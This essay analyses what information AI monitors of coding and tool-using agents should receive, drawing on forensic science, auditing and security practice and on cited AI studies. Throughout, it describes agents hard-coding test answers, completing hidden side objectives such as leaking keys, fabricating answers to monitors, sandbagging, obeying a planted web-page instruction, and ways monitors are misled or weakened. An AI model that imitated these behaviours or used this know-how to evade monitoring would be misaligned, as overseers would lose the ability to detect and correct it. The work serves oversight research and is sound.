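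A chain of thought can contain both kinds of information. If the working-days agent writes "this is cheating", that is something like a confession. The agent might instead write that the company's calendar file defines only two periods, which could explain why honest code would contain just two fixed values. This second statement is task-relevant, and the monitor can check it by opening the file.

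The analogy has an important gap, though. A forensic examiner can ignore a confession because a jury will hear about it later. A monitor that blocks actions on its own authority is both examiner and jury, so if nobody else reads the agent's admission, excellent evidence goes unused.

The commission's rule could also reduce accuracy. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) calls the commission's views a significant step forward, but raises the question of what should happen if potentially biasing information would make the examiner's conclusions more accurate. It notes that statisticians often accept a biased estimator because its results tend to fall closer to the truth.

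Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives the main reason for withholding information such as a confession from an examiner. An examiner who knows about the confession may be right more often and still make the court's decision worse, because jurors count the confession twice, once directly and once through the examiner's conclusion. This is known as the criminalist's paradox.

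The same thing could happen when a person reviews a monitor's flags. Suppose 2% of runs involve cheating, and that the code and the reasoning in a particular run each multiply the odds of cheating by ten. If the two are independent, the odds rise from 1:49 to 100:49, a 67% chance of cheating. A reviewer can get this right by combining a blind monitor's verdict with their own reading of the reasoning. But if the monitor has already used the reasoning and the reviewer doesn't realise it, the reviewer multiplies by ten again and gets 95%.

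Thompson also models what happens if context leads examiners to accept a weaker resemblance as a match. At the threshold that examiners used in a large accuracy study, a reported match was about 500 times more likely for prints from the same source than for prints from different sources. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation halved that figure, and lowering it by about one standard deviation cut it to 39. The model doesn't establish how far context moves the threshold in practice, but it shows that a small shift can make a reported match much weaker evidence.

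### Judging first and seeing the context later

Some information is both necessary and biasing, so it can't be withheld permanently. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually, but seeing it first may lead the examiner to find its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Sequential Unmasking* proposes that analysts in DNA laboratories interpret the crime-scene sample before they learn the suspect's profile. According to the National Commission on Forensic Science, the FBI has reportedly adopted a similar procedure for fingerprints.

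The original version let examiners revise their first analysis freely if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too lenient, since a documented change can still be biased. Their method, linear sequential unmasking, requires examiners to analyse the trace by itself, record the result and state how confident they are before they see the suspect's print. After seeing it, they may change their analysis only within limits.

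The letter offers several possible limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their analysis but not delete from it. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgements easily, but require a blind review by a second examiner before they reverse a confident one, or forbid such reversals entirely.

The best order for reviewing evidence isn't always obvious. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in an invented abuse case. The file contained a video of the child's interview, a transcript of it and a statement from the suspect. Nineteen would have started with the transcript, then watched the video and then turned to the suspect's statement, while 16 would have watched the video first and then read the transcript. Those who preferred the video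 first called it the original and most accurate record. Others worried that the child's visible emotions might sway them. Under an expanded version of the unmasking method, evaluators should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, but the psychologists evidently disagreed about how biasing the video was.

### A staged monitor

In the working-days case, the monitor would first receive the user's request, the record of commands and the edited function, but not the agent's reasoning or closing message. Comments in the code are also the agent's words, so a strict version of the method would remove them too. The monitor would then record a verdict, its confidence level and the lines of code supporting the verdict, which here are the two hard-coded values.

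The monitor then reads the reasoning. It may add new concerns freely, but to withdraw a confident flag it must cite a fact it can verify outside the agent's text, such as the contents of the calendar file. A claim like "the tests define the specification" wouldn't qualify.

Sending every disagreement between the blind and informed versions to a stronger monitor would also repair the escalation chain that Howe and Carroll criticised. Every case they counted is one where the two verdicts differ, so the stronger monitor would have received all of them. Suppose that in the 1,000 runs each version wrongly flags 20 honest runs, with 10 flagged by both. The two versions then disagree about 20 honest runs and 10 cheating ones. The stronger monitor has to read 30 runs instead of 1,000, but it does not receive the three cheating runs that both versions missed.

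A simpler rule would flag a run if either version of the monitor flags it. In the example, this rule catches 17 of the 20 cheats, while the informed monitor alone catches 14, but it raises false alarms from 20 to 30. A fair test would also lower the informed monitor's threshold until it produced 30 false alarms, then check whether it still caught fewer than 17 cheats.

Recording an early verdict could itself introduce bias. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors tended to stick to their earlier tentative verdicts. Human examiners can't forget their first impressions, but a developer can give the reasoning, without the blind verdict, to a fresh copy of the monitor and then compare the two verdicts. This requires a second call to the monitor for every run.

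### Asking the agent

A monitor that has reviewed an agent's actions and explanation can still question the agent. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interactive Monitoring*. They gave five agents ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking and file systems, and each a side objective that the user hadn't asked for. One agent, for example, had to email meeting agendas and also leak an internal key. The monitor, usually Claude Opus 4.7, could ask about anything the agent had already done, but it couldn't block actions or stop the run.

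Agents that expected live oversight but received no questions completed the side objective in 46.0% of runs. When the monitor asked frequent questions about what it had seen, the rate fell to 20.7%. The confidence interval for this 25-point drop is wide, from about 9 to 43 points, but two repetitions gave similar results. Generic questions barely helped, leaving the rate at 44.4%. Continued questioning seems to have mattered. In separate runs that shared the same first question, 44.0% of agents completed the side objective if the monitor then stopped asking, compared with 21.3% if it continued.

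The answers were much less useful than the questions. Shan and colleagues had other models rate how suspicious a run looked just before the first question, then with the question added, and then with the agent's answer added. Seeing the question helped the raters tell which agents had a side objective, perhaps because it showed what had caught the monitor's attention. Seeing the answer did not consistently help further. In a version that allowed agents to deceive the monitor, questioning still reduced completion by about 21 points, even though more than a quarter of the answers that raters could assess contained verifiable fabrications.

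Live questioning therefore seems more useful for changing an agent's behaviour than for finding out what it was doing. In a staged system, the monitor should record its verdict before it asks anything, because the agent may behave differently afterwards. The monitor should treat the agent's answer as cautiously as its chain of thought, since the agent produces both.

The experiment also gives some evidence against complete blinding. Averaged over three monitors, questioning reduced completion of side objectives less when the monitor saw only the agent's actions than when it also saw the agent's reasoning. But action-only questioning still cut completion by 18 points when agents were told to conceal the side objective.

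Frequent questions can make agents worse at harmless tasks. Opus asked an average of 9.9 per run on these tasks, and the agents' success fell by an estimated 9 points. A more selective policy appeared to do less harm to ordinary work, but agents completed the side objective in 29.3% of runs under it. Each question also came after the action that prompted it, so even a perfect question couldn't undo an action such as sending an email. Shan and colleagues assigned the side objectives themselves, so the results may not carry over to agents that develop such aims on their own.

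### When only the reasoning shows intent

Blinding works worst when innocent and guilty agents do the same thing. Suppose one agent forgets about public holidays, while another remembers them but leaves them out because the visible tests don't check for them. Both submit identical functions, so a monitor that sees only the conduct must flag both or neither.

If 6 of the 20 cheats are of this kind, and 60 honest runs contain the same mistake, then flagging every run with that mistake produces ten false alarms for every cheat caught. A developer who can't accept that many false alarms will miss all six cheats, however capable the blind monitor is. One sentence of the agent's reasoning might be enough to tell the cheats from the honest runs.

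How much a monitor needs the agent's explanation depends on the monitor's job. A monitor that decides whether to let a delete command run can often ignore the motive, because the command would delete the files either way. Anthropic's monitor does this kind of work, so permanently hiding the agent's explanation from it is easier to defend. A developer who wants to know whether a model cheats deliberately, and whether to trust the next version with more responsibility, needs evidence of intent.

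A staged monitor can handle these cases if its blind verdict can be "inconclusive." Fingerprint examiners may report that result as well as a match or an exclusion, and a monitor could do the same for the function without holidays. It would then use the agent's reasoning only to settle what it could not judge from the conduct.

Ambiguous cases are also where persuasion is likely to work best. Dror and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which an emotional story affected students' judgements of unclear fingerprints but had little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't. A developer with one expensive, hard-to-fool monitor and many cheap ones should probably save the expensive one for runs that the blind monitor marks as inconclusive.

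## Whether the monitor should know the policy's reward and goals

A monitor that can't tell a cheat from a mistake needs evidence of motive, which can come from the developer as well as from the agent's reasoning. The developer knows what training rewarded and may suspect that the policy has picked up a bad habit. Sharing this would show the monitor where to look, but it could also lead it to judge runs by the wrong standard or to flag the habit in runs where it's absent.

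### Instructions, rules, rewards and learned goals

In the working-days case, the user instructed the policy to repair the function. The developer's rules might forbid hard-coding the expected answers. Training rewarded the policy for passing visible tests. The policy's learned goal is whatever it has actually come to pursue, which might be passing tests, satisfying users or just finishing the task.

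A developer can give the monitor the instruction, the rules and the reward, because all three exist in writing or in code. The learned goal isn't written down, so someone has to infer it from what the policy does, and the inference may be wrong.

These four often differ. If the user had asked for a placeholder that returns fixed values until a colleague finishes the real function, the same two lines would be good work, and a monitor that hadn't seen the request would wrongly flag them. The reward also doesn't determine what the policy learns. Anwar and colleagues trained the same model on the same maths problems three times, with a reward that combined the flawed grade with a monitor's approval. The model rarely exploited the flaw in two of the runs but exploited it on nearly every problem in the third, so someone who knew only the reward couldn't have told which run was which.

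### What auditors do with a bonus contract

Financial auditors look at what the people they check are paid for. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, tells them in *AS 2110* to read executives' employment and pay contracts. It also tells them to consider looking into other senior managers' incentive pay, including special bonuses and recent changes, and asking the head of the board's pay committee how the committee designed the executives' pay. The reason, according to a note in the standard, is that a performance measure that determines someone's pay can create pressure to manipulate the accounts, either to reach the target or to hide that the company missed it.

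Suppose executives receive a bonus if annual sales reach $100 million, and the company reports $100.2 million. An auditor who has read the bonus contract will look hard at a $3 million order booked on December 31. But the contract can't show whether the company was entitled to count that order in December, and a competent auditor wouldn't treat the bonus as a reason to approve the entry. The auditor needs the accounting rules and the shipping records to decide.

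A monitor can use a reward in the same way. The numbers 5 and 21 look arbitrary until the monitor learns that they are the expected answers in the only two tests that count toward the reward. This information also meets the forensic commission's criterion of task relevance, because an exact match with the rewarded answers is much more likely if the agent copied them than if it worked out the calendar logic.

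The comparison has its limits. An executive will actually collect the bonus, whereas an agent in ordinary use usually collects nothing. Its reward belongs to the past and matters only through the habits that training left behind. So a pay contract is probably a better guide to an executive's motives than grader code is to a policy's. (Auditors must also be independent of the company, a separate requirement that many monitors would fail.)

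### A standard outside the reward

Anwar and colleagues built a Python environment with two visible tests and one held back. A program that earns the reward but fails the held-back test counts as a hack, and a monitor that judges by the reward would miss it.

Now imagine two simple monitors for this environment. The first reruns the two visible tests, and the second runs the held-out test as well. Applied to three possible repairs of the working-days function, they would give these verdicts:

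| Repair | Visible tests | Held-out test | First monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calendar logic | Pass | Pass | Approves | Approves |
| Returns 5 and 21 | Pass | Fail | Approves | Flags |
| Honest attempt that forgets public holidays | Pass | Fail | Approves | Flags |

The first monitor misses every hack, because a hack by definition passes the visible tests. By the end of training on the flawed reward, nearly all of the policy's programs were hacks, and this monitor would have approved every one of them. A more capable monitor that judged only by the reward would do no better, because hacks and honest successes earn the same reward. To tell them apart, the monitor needs a standard that the reward doesn't contain, such as the held-out test, the user's request or a rule against hard-coding.

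A language model used as a monitor could make the same mistake in a less obvious way. If its instructions describe the agent's job as passing the two tests, it may reasonably conclude that the agent did its job. The developer would then be supplying the excuse the agent offered in the previous section, that "the tests define the specification."

The developer also has to keep the outside standard out of the reward. If the developer added the third test to the reward, a policy trained repeatedly on the same problems could learn that answer too, and the developer would need a fourth test.

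Even the second monitor can't distinguish the honest mistake in the last row from the cheat. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built an environment around this ambiguity. An agent must match a set of orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. Its tools let it remove orders from the list, or mark an order complete without doing the work.

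Kezendirane gives three scripted runs with six orders each. In the first, the agent honestly processes all six but makes mistakes in three. In the second, it processes three and marks all six complete. In the third, it processes three and removes the others from the list. Every run gets a perfect visible score with half the orders handled correctly, so neither the reward nor a check of the results can distinguish the honest run from the other two.

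Undoing the suspicious step and recalculating the score distinguishes the honest run from the others. Restoring the removed orders, or clearing the unsupported completion marks, cuts the score from 100% to 50%. The honest run has nothing to undo, so its score stays at 100%. This method requires full knowledge of the reward but never uses a high reward as evidence of good work.

Someone must still decide beforehand which steps count as manipulation, because the calculation shows only how much a step contributed to the score, not whether the step was legitimate. For example, deleting the two hard-coded lines from the working-days function would make the visible tests fail, but so would deleting correct calendar logic.

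### Monitors that know the exploit

Language models don't always make good use of information about a reward. In the earlier experiment, rewritten instructions that described the flaw in the grading cut Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms on maths solutions, but that description may not explain the drop. The instructions also told the monitor to demand clear evidence in the reasoning and not to infer cheating from the final answer alone, which would reduce false alarms even if the monitor knew nothing about the flaw. They also got the flaw slightly wrong, saying that the grader accepted the correct answer with its sign reversed when it accepted any negative number.

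Kezendirane's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of what the monitor knows. A small Llama model attempted the order-matching task 60 times. It tried one of the two known exploits in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35. One set of instructions told the monitors that only those two actions counted as manipulation. The other set defined manipulation as anything that raises the visible score without real progress, and gave the two actions as examples. It also asked separately whether the agent had finished the task, so the definition wasn't the only difference. The monitors saw the full log and notes on what each action had changed.

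| Monitor | Definition of manipulation | Exploits caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The two actions only | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | The two actions only | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Fixed rules in code | The two actions only | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

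The small monitor flagged either too much or too little. Gemini did better, but a simple program that checked for the two actions beat both. With only 14 exploits, the differences between Gemini's two rows could easily be due to chance. Even so, if a developer can describe an exploit precisely, it seems better to write a rule for it than to explain it to a language model.

Exploits nobody has described are the main reason to use a language model as the monitor. Kezendirane tested one with scripted runs in which the agent raised its share of completed orders by adding and completing orders from outside its assignment. No instructions mentioned this trick. Gemini usually described the extra work accurately, but it flagged none of the first 5 runs and none of 25 new ones, even when its instructions defined manipulation by the effect on the score. It treated the runs as unfinished work. The small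 Llama model, given the log, flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened, so its flags are weak evidence that it recognized the exploit.

I would not conclude from a toy task and one inexpensive model that disclosure is useless against new exploits.

A stronger monitor might make the connection that Gemini missed. But a monitor can know the definition and still be unable to apply it, which is the same elicitation error described in the earlier sections.

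A monitor should not be told some facts about training. *Context Over Content* (2026) kept 1,520 responses fixed and changed only a sentence telling AI judges what would follow from their verdicts. The judges became more lenient, and their written reasoning never mentioned the sentence. A monitor doesn't need to know that a flag will lead the developer to retrain or withdraw the policy, because this has no bearing on whether the agent cheated.

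### How good are suspicions about goals?

A learned goal is harder to disclose because the developer first has to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator can do this. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and hard-coding test answers for impossible problems and presenting them as complete solutions. Further training made the models less likely to admit the behaviour when asked.

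The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't know which behaviour it was looking for. It questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools:

| Investigator's access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
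| Chat, plus a tool that alters activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

More access sometimes made the investigator perform worse. The success rates also overstate how far to trust any one suspicion, because a successful run can include nine wrong guesses out of ten. A developer who passed all ten guesses to a monitor would be giving it mostly false leads.

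The study does suggest why a correct suspicion would be valuable. For the models that hard-coded test answers, one tool found internal features related to competitive programming, a strong clue. The investigators still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for hard-coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. A monitor that already had the right hypothesis could go straight to checking it.

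Giving the investigator records of earlier tests helped it identify one type of model but made it worse at identifying another. The records came from Petri, a tool in which one model acts out scenarios meant to provoke misconduct in another. With them, the investigator identified the models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified the models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Investigators who read summaries of the records questioned the model about a third as often as those without the records, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the records, such as self-preservation, that the others almost never raised.

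Human auditors can go wrong in a similar way. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or underperforming on tests to hide what they could do. Two were sandbagging. After up to 160 person-hours, the team had flagged one of them and all three models that weren't sandbagging, so only one of its five verdicts was correct. With permission to train the models and up to 80 more hours, it got two of the five right.

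This is a harsh test, because an opposing team had deliberately given the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The game shows that people who know which offence they are looking for can still mistake harmless quirks for it. But it can't show that suspicion caused the false alarms, because no second team examined the same models without knowing what to look for.

A record of the policy's past offences may be less useful than it sounds. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor transcripts of the target model on a benchmark for reward hacking. The auditor then provoked much more reward hacking in all four pairings of auditor and target, with the average score rising from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 in one of them. But most of the increase also appeared when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract, suggesting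 that the target's own history added little. When Slater and colleagues switched to another set of instructions for the same behaviour, the benefit of the transcripts disappeared on their main scoring. The experiment tested provoking misconduct, though, and the results may be different for spotting it in a finished run.

### What a suspicion does to the verdict

Telling the monitor about a suspected goal changes its estimate of how likely cheating is before it examines the run. Suppose some feature of the code multiplies the odds of cheating by ten. If 2% of runs involve cheating, the chance rises to 17%. If the developer tells the monitor that this policy cheats in 20% of runs, the same code raises the chance to 71%, and the monitor will probably flag it. The flag is justified if the 20% figure is accurate. If that figure describes an older version of the policy and the true rate is now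 2%, five out of six such flags will be false.

Real monitors may not weigh the information this sensibly. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the full record of an agent's run and tools to run code and inspect files. Each judge's verdict on a run was the majority of three assessments. The researchers then had the judge assess the run three more times, with an added note saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, a false note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct.

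In most cases where a note misled one of the two Claude judges, it had investigated and stated the right conclusion before deferring to the expert. Notes alleging failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success on four of the five sets of tasks, so a false suspicion is especially likely to produce false alarms.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the notes overturned 18% of its correct verdicts but also corrected 30% of its wrong ones. Whether notes help overall depends on how often they are right. Suppose a monitor is right in 90 of 100 runs, and every run gets a note that is right with probability q, independently of the monitor. The notes then spoil 90 × (1 − q) × 0.18 verdicts and repair 10 × q × 0.30. These are equal when q is about 0.84, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, notes that are right less often than that do more harm than good. Given how the investigators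 and the human team performed, few suspicions about hidden goals would meet that standard.

Adding one line to the instructions that warned the judge not to defer to earlier reviews cut the harmful changes to 5% and the helpful ones to 12%. By the same calculation, a note would then need to be correct about 79% of the time. Brown and colleagues knew what kind of note the judge would receive when they wrote that line, so it might work less well elsewhere.

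These notes included a claim about the run's outcome, which a suspicion about the policy's goals does not. Wording also mattered in a further test with Sonnet, where telling the judge that the agent had made a particular kind of error swayed it far more than asking it to check for that error. A developer who suspects that a policy hard-codes answers could therefore leave out the accusation and ask the monitor to compare every fixed value in the submitted code with the expected answers in the visible tests. In a staged system, the developer can make that request after the monitor has recorded its first verdict.

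## What separation of duties asks of a checker

An agent's explanation or a developer's suspicion can mislead a monitor, which is one reason to withhold it. Accountants and security engineers restrict their checkers for another reason, to stop one person from doing something wrong and then hiding it. Their main tool is separation of duties, the rule that whoever carries out an act may not also approve or check it.

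Organisations that follow separation of duties mostly limit what a checker may do and who can give the checker orders. They are much less restrictive about what the checker may see, and when they do restrict it, the reason is usually to protect secrets. So the rule isn't a strong argument for telling an AI monitor as little as possible about the policy, though it can sound like one.

### A payment and three people

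Imagine that a company receives a $4,800 invoice for office chairs. Three employees deal with it:

| Role | Sees | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The invoice and the requester's own earlier requests | Enter a payment request |
| Approver | The request, the invoice and the department's budget | Release or refuse the payment |
| Reconciler | All of the above, plus the ledger, the bank statement and the delivery records | Report a mismatch to the finance director |

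Suppose the requester invented the supplier and put a personal bank account on the invoice. If the requester could also approve payments, they could steal the money without anyone else making a mistake. With a separate approver, the requester has to fool a second person, which might work because invoices are easy to forge.

A reconciler who saw only the ledger and the bank statement would find that the books balance, because both show $4,800 going to the same supplier. The reconciler could discover that no chairs had arrived by checking the delivery records or walking around the office.

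Of the three roles, the reconciler sees the most but has the fewest permissions, because a reconciler who could edit the ledger could hide a theft, and one who could also release payments could steal the money and then hide it.

David Clark and David Wilson discussed a similar purchase in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military computer security. Military security concentrated on keeping secrets, but they argued that in most commercial systems the integrity of information matters more than its confidentiality. *Commercial Security*, which summarises their argument, gives the example of a stock list, which a company can check by counting the stock. Somebody has to read the records to keep them accurate, even though secrecy requires limiting who can read them.

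### Two keys and least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computer security. One is separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs only one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and a thief then has to deceive or corrupt both holders. Another is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

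Separation of privilege restricts what one party can do alone. Neither keyholder can open a safe-deposit box without the other, but both may know what is in it. Least privilege also restricts what a party can read, and Saltzer and Schroeder give the military's need-to-know rule as an example. Least privilege is therefore the better argument for withholding information from a monitor.

Even so, what people need to know depends on their job. The paper describes a warehouse whose inventory reports might reveal how well the manager is doing. To protect the manager's privacy, the company might restrict the reports to people with a legitimate reason to judge the manager's work. The checker would still have access to them, unlike curious colleagues.

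The US standards agency NIST still treats these as two separate requirements in its catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires organisations to identify the duties they need to separate and to set access rights accordingly. One of NIST's examples, which applies to monitors, is that the security staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit function.

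AC-6, NIST's control on least privilege, applies to software processes as well as people, so it would cover both an AI monitor and the employee who runs it. An addition to AC-6, listed by the US government's cloud-security programme FedRAMP, requires people with access to security functions to use an ordinary account for their other work. Someone who can change a monitor's settings would therefore use a separate account to browse the web.

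### Auditors and software verifiers

Internal auditors work for the organisation they check, so their profession has rules to protect their objectivity. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, an audit department has unrestricted access to the records, staff and property it needs. But the standards presume that auditors have lost their objectivity about an activity if they were responsible for it within the previous 12 months. The institute's model charter also bars auditors from operational duties and from approving transactions outside their own department. The head of audit answers to the board, which makes it harder for a manager to suppress an unwelcome finding.

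Under separation of duties, an auditor may read every invoice the company has paid, but an employee who approved invoices can't audit them later.

Engineers sometimes use a stricter arrangement, independent verification, for systems whose failure could kill people. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in developing the system and that they form their own understanding of the problem it should solve. Managerial independence means that they decide what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so the developers can't end an investigation by cutting its funding.

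An internal audit department would struggle to meet the financial condition, since the company it audits pays for it. It relies on reporting to the board instead. But both internal auditors and independent verifiers can see the important evidence. Verifiers read the requirements, the design and the code, and couldn't do their job without them.

Technical independence does affect how a checker should use what it reads. A verifier who started from the working-days agent's claim that "the tests define the specification" would have adopted the agent's understanding of the problem. This is another reason for a staged monitor to read the agent's explanation last.

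### Secrets

A monitor that reads everything an agent reads also collects the agent's secrets. Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents, each with the password to a different customer's database. An intruder who breaks into a monitor that stores all 200 logs gets every password, rather than the one they would get from a single agent's session.

Human checkers have this problem too. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems and their risks, examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Such work can leave one small organisation holding confidential information from several rivals. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.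 METR's *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Developers can often protect secrets without hiding much evidence. A simple program can replace each password in a log with a label before the monitor reads it. The monitor can then detect that the agent sent "password 17" to an outside address, but it never receives the password itself. Developers can also start a new copy of the monitor for each session, so that no copy holds more than one customer's data. But a monitor confined to one session can't detect that an agent did something slightly odd in fifty sessions.

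Another option is to restrict what the monitor can output. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term confinement for letting a borrowed program read data while ensuring that it can't release them. If a monitor's only output is a yes-or-no flag for each run, it can release at most one bit per run, so leaking a random 128-bit encryption key in full would take at least 128 runs. A monitor that writes a paragraph about each flag could leak the whole key in a single report.

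Human reviewers do need that paragraph, because a bare flag doesn't show them where to look. The 1975 paper mentions a system, ADEPT, that automatically gave each new file the highest classification of any data used to create it. A developer could treat a monitor's reports the same way and show them only to people who are allowed to read the underlying logs.

### Dividing the work around a policy

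The policy is like the requester in the payment example. A monitor that can block a command before it runs, like the one in Claude Code, is like the approver, and one that reads the logs afterwards is like the reconciler. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of the dangers from its own models, also treats these as separate safeguards. It covers monitoring after the fact in one part and measures that block actions in another.

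An approver takes part in the operation, so someone has to check the approver too. If a blocking monitor lets through a command that deletes the wrong files, the team that runs the monitor has a reason to play down the mistake. NIST's example about access and audit suggests giving the review to a different team, whose own monitor would receive all of the first monitor's inputs and decisions.

Reviewing takes very little power to act. A monitor checking the working-days function has to read the request, the log and the files, but it doesn't need to change the user's project. If it could, it might introduce errors or follow an instruction planted in a file. Running a held-out test is a borderline case because it means executing code. The monitor can run the test on a disposable copy of the project and leave the original alone.

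The agent's write access also needs limits. As Saltzer and Schroeder point out, an intruder can sabotage information without seeing it. An agent that can write to the disk holding its log might erase the evidence even if it cannot read the log. The software that carries out the agent's commands should therefore keep the log where neither the agent nor the monitor can change it. Clark and Wilson wanted a similar log, one that let programs add entries but not alter existing ones.

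Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on records to reveal a break-in, because a clever attacker can erase the traces from a computer, whereas a burglar who forces a filing cabinet leaves it damaged. METR now argues that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

Separating the people may be harder than separating the programs. A team that has spent months training a policy usually wants to release it, and it can make the policy look better by making the monitor less sensitive. The earlier monitor caught 10 of 20 cheating runs. If the team raises the threshold until the monitor catches only 5, the number of confirmed incidents halves even though the policy cheats just as often. So a different team should set the threshold and keep the labelled test cases.

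The monitor's code needs the same protection. If a developer lets coding agents maintain its internal software, the policy could edit the program that checks it. To prevent this, the developer can deny the agents write access to that code or require a person outside the policy's team to approve every change.

### What copies of a model lack

Separation of duties works among people partly because each person has something to lose. An approver who knowingly passes a forged invoice risks dismissal or prosecution, and gains nothing unless the requester offers a share. Two copies of a model have no separate careers, bank accounts or legal liability. A developer can tell one copy that it is the approver and change its permissions, but this doesn't give it a reputation of its own to protect. The copies may also have the same blind spots, which makes the second copy's approval even less valuable.

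Separating duties still gives some protection when the agent and the checker are copies of the same model, because part of that protection doesn't depend on motives. A copy without write access can't alter a file, however it reasons. Copies that read different material also won't necessarily fall for the same trick. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to upload the user's files, and the agent obeys it. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code doesn't receive tool results, so it would see an upload that the user hadn't requested but not the instruction that caused it.

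This is an exception to the claim that separation of duties doesn't limit what the checker can see. A two-key system offers little protection if the same deception can reach both keyholders, so there is a case for not showing the monitor text that outsiders can write. But the monitor may then raise more false alarms, because a tool result can also contain the innocent explanation for the agent's next action.

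Since the copies can't bear any liability, it has to fall on the people and companies that run them. Who directs the monitor therefore matters even more than for a human checker, who can refuse an improper order and resign. Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses misalignment, the danger that the company's models pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and includes a review of that assessment by Claude, the company's own model. The review could hardly count as independent under IEEE 1012, because the assessment concerned Claude models and Anthropic trained the reviewer and controlled its work, though Claude may well have found real weaknesses in the argument.

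### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside organisation can offer more independence, if the company gives it access. Anthropic's Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples the company withheld from the public. METR therefore had more information than an ordinary reader but much less than an auditor would expect, like a reconciler who receives the accounts department's full write-up without the bank statements. METR has had more direct access on other occasions. In work it published in March 2026, a staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found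 several new vulnerabilities.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

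So the extra access changed their view of a safeguard without overturning the overall conclusion. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would be more serious with later models, because limited capabilities are less reassuring as models improve.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that its feedback led only to minor changes, none of which affected their conclusions. But the reviewers still needed Anthropic's permission to publish, so the arrangement fell short of managerial independence. The veto also makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, because readers might never hear of a review that the company stopped.

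METR worked under different terms for two reports it published in November. Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data and could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

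Under these terms the reviewers saw a great deal, but outsiders couldn't check most of the best evidence and had to trust METR's reading of it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they shouldn't trust it. The essay responds to a September promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges objects that METR, with about 35 staff, is far too small to check a company of Anthropic's size, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it grants. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that houses some of those employees.

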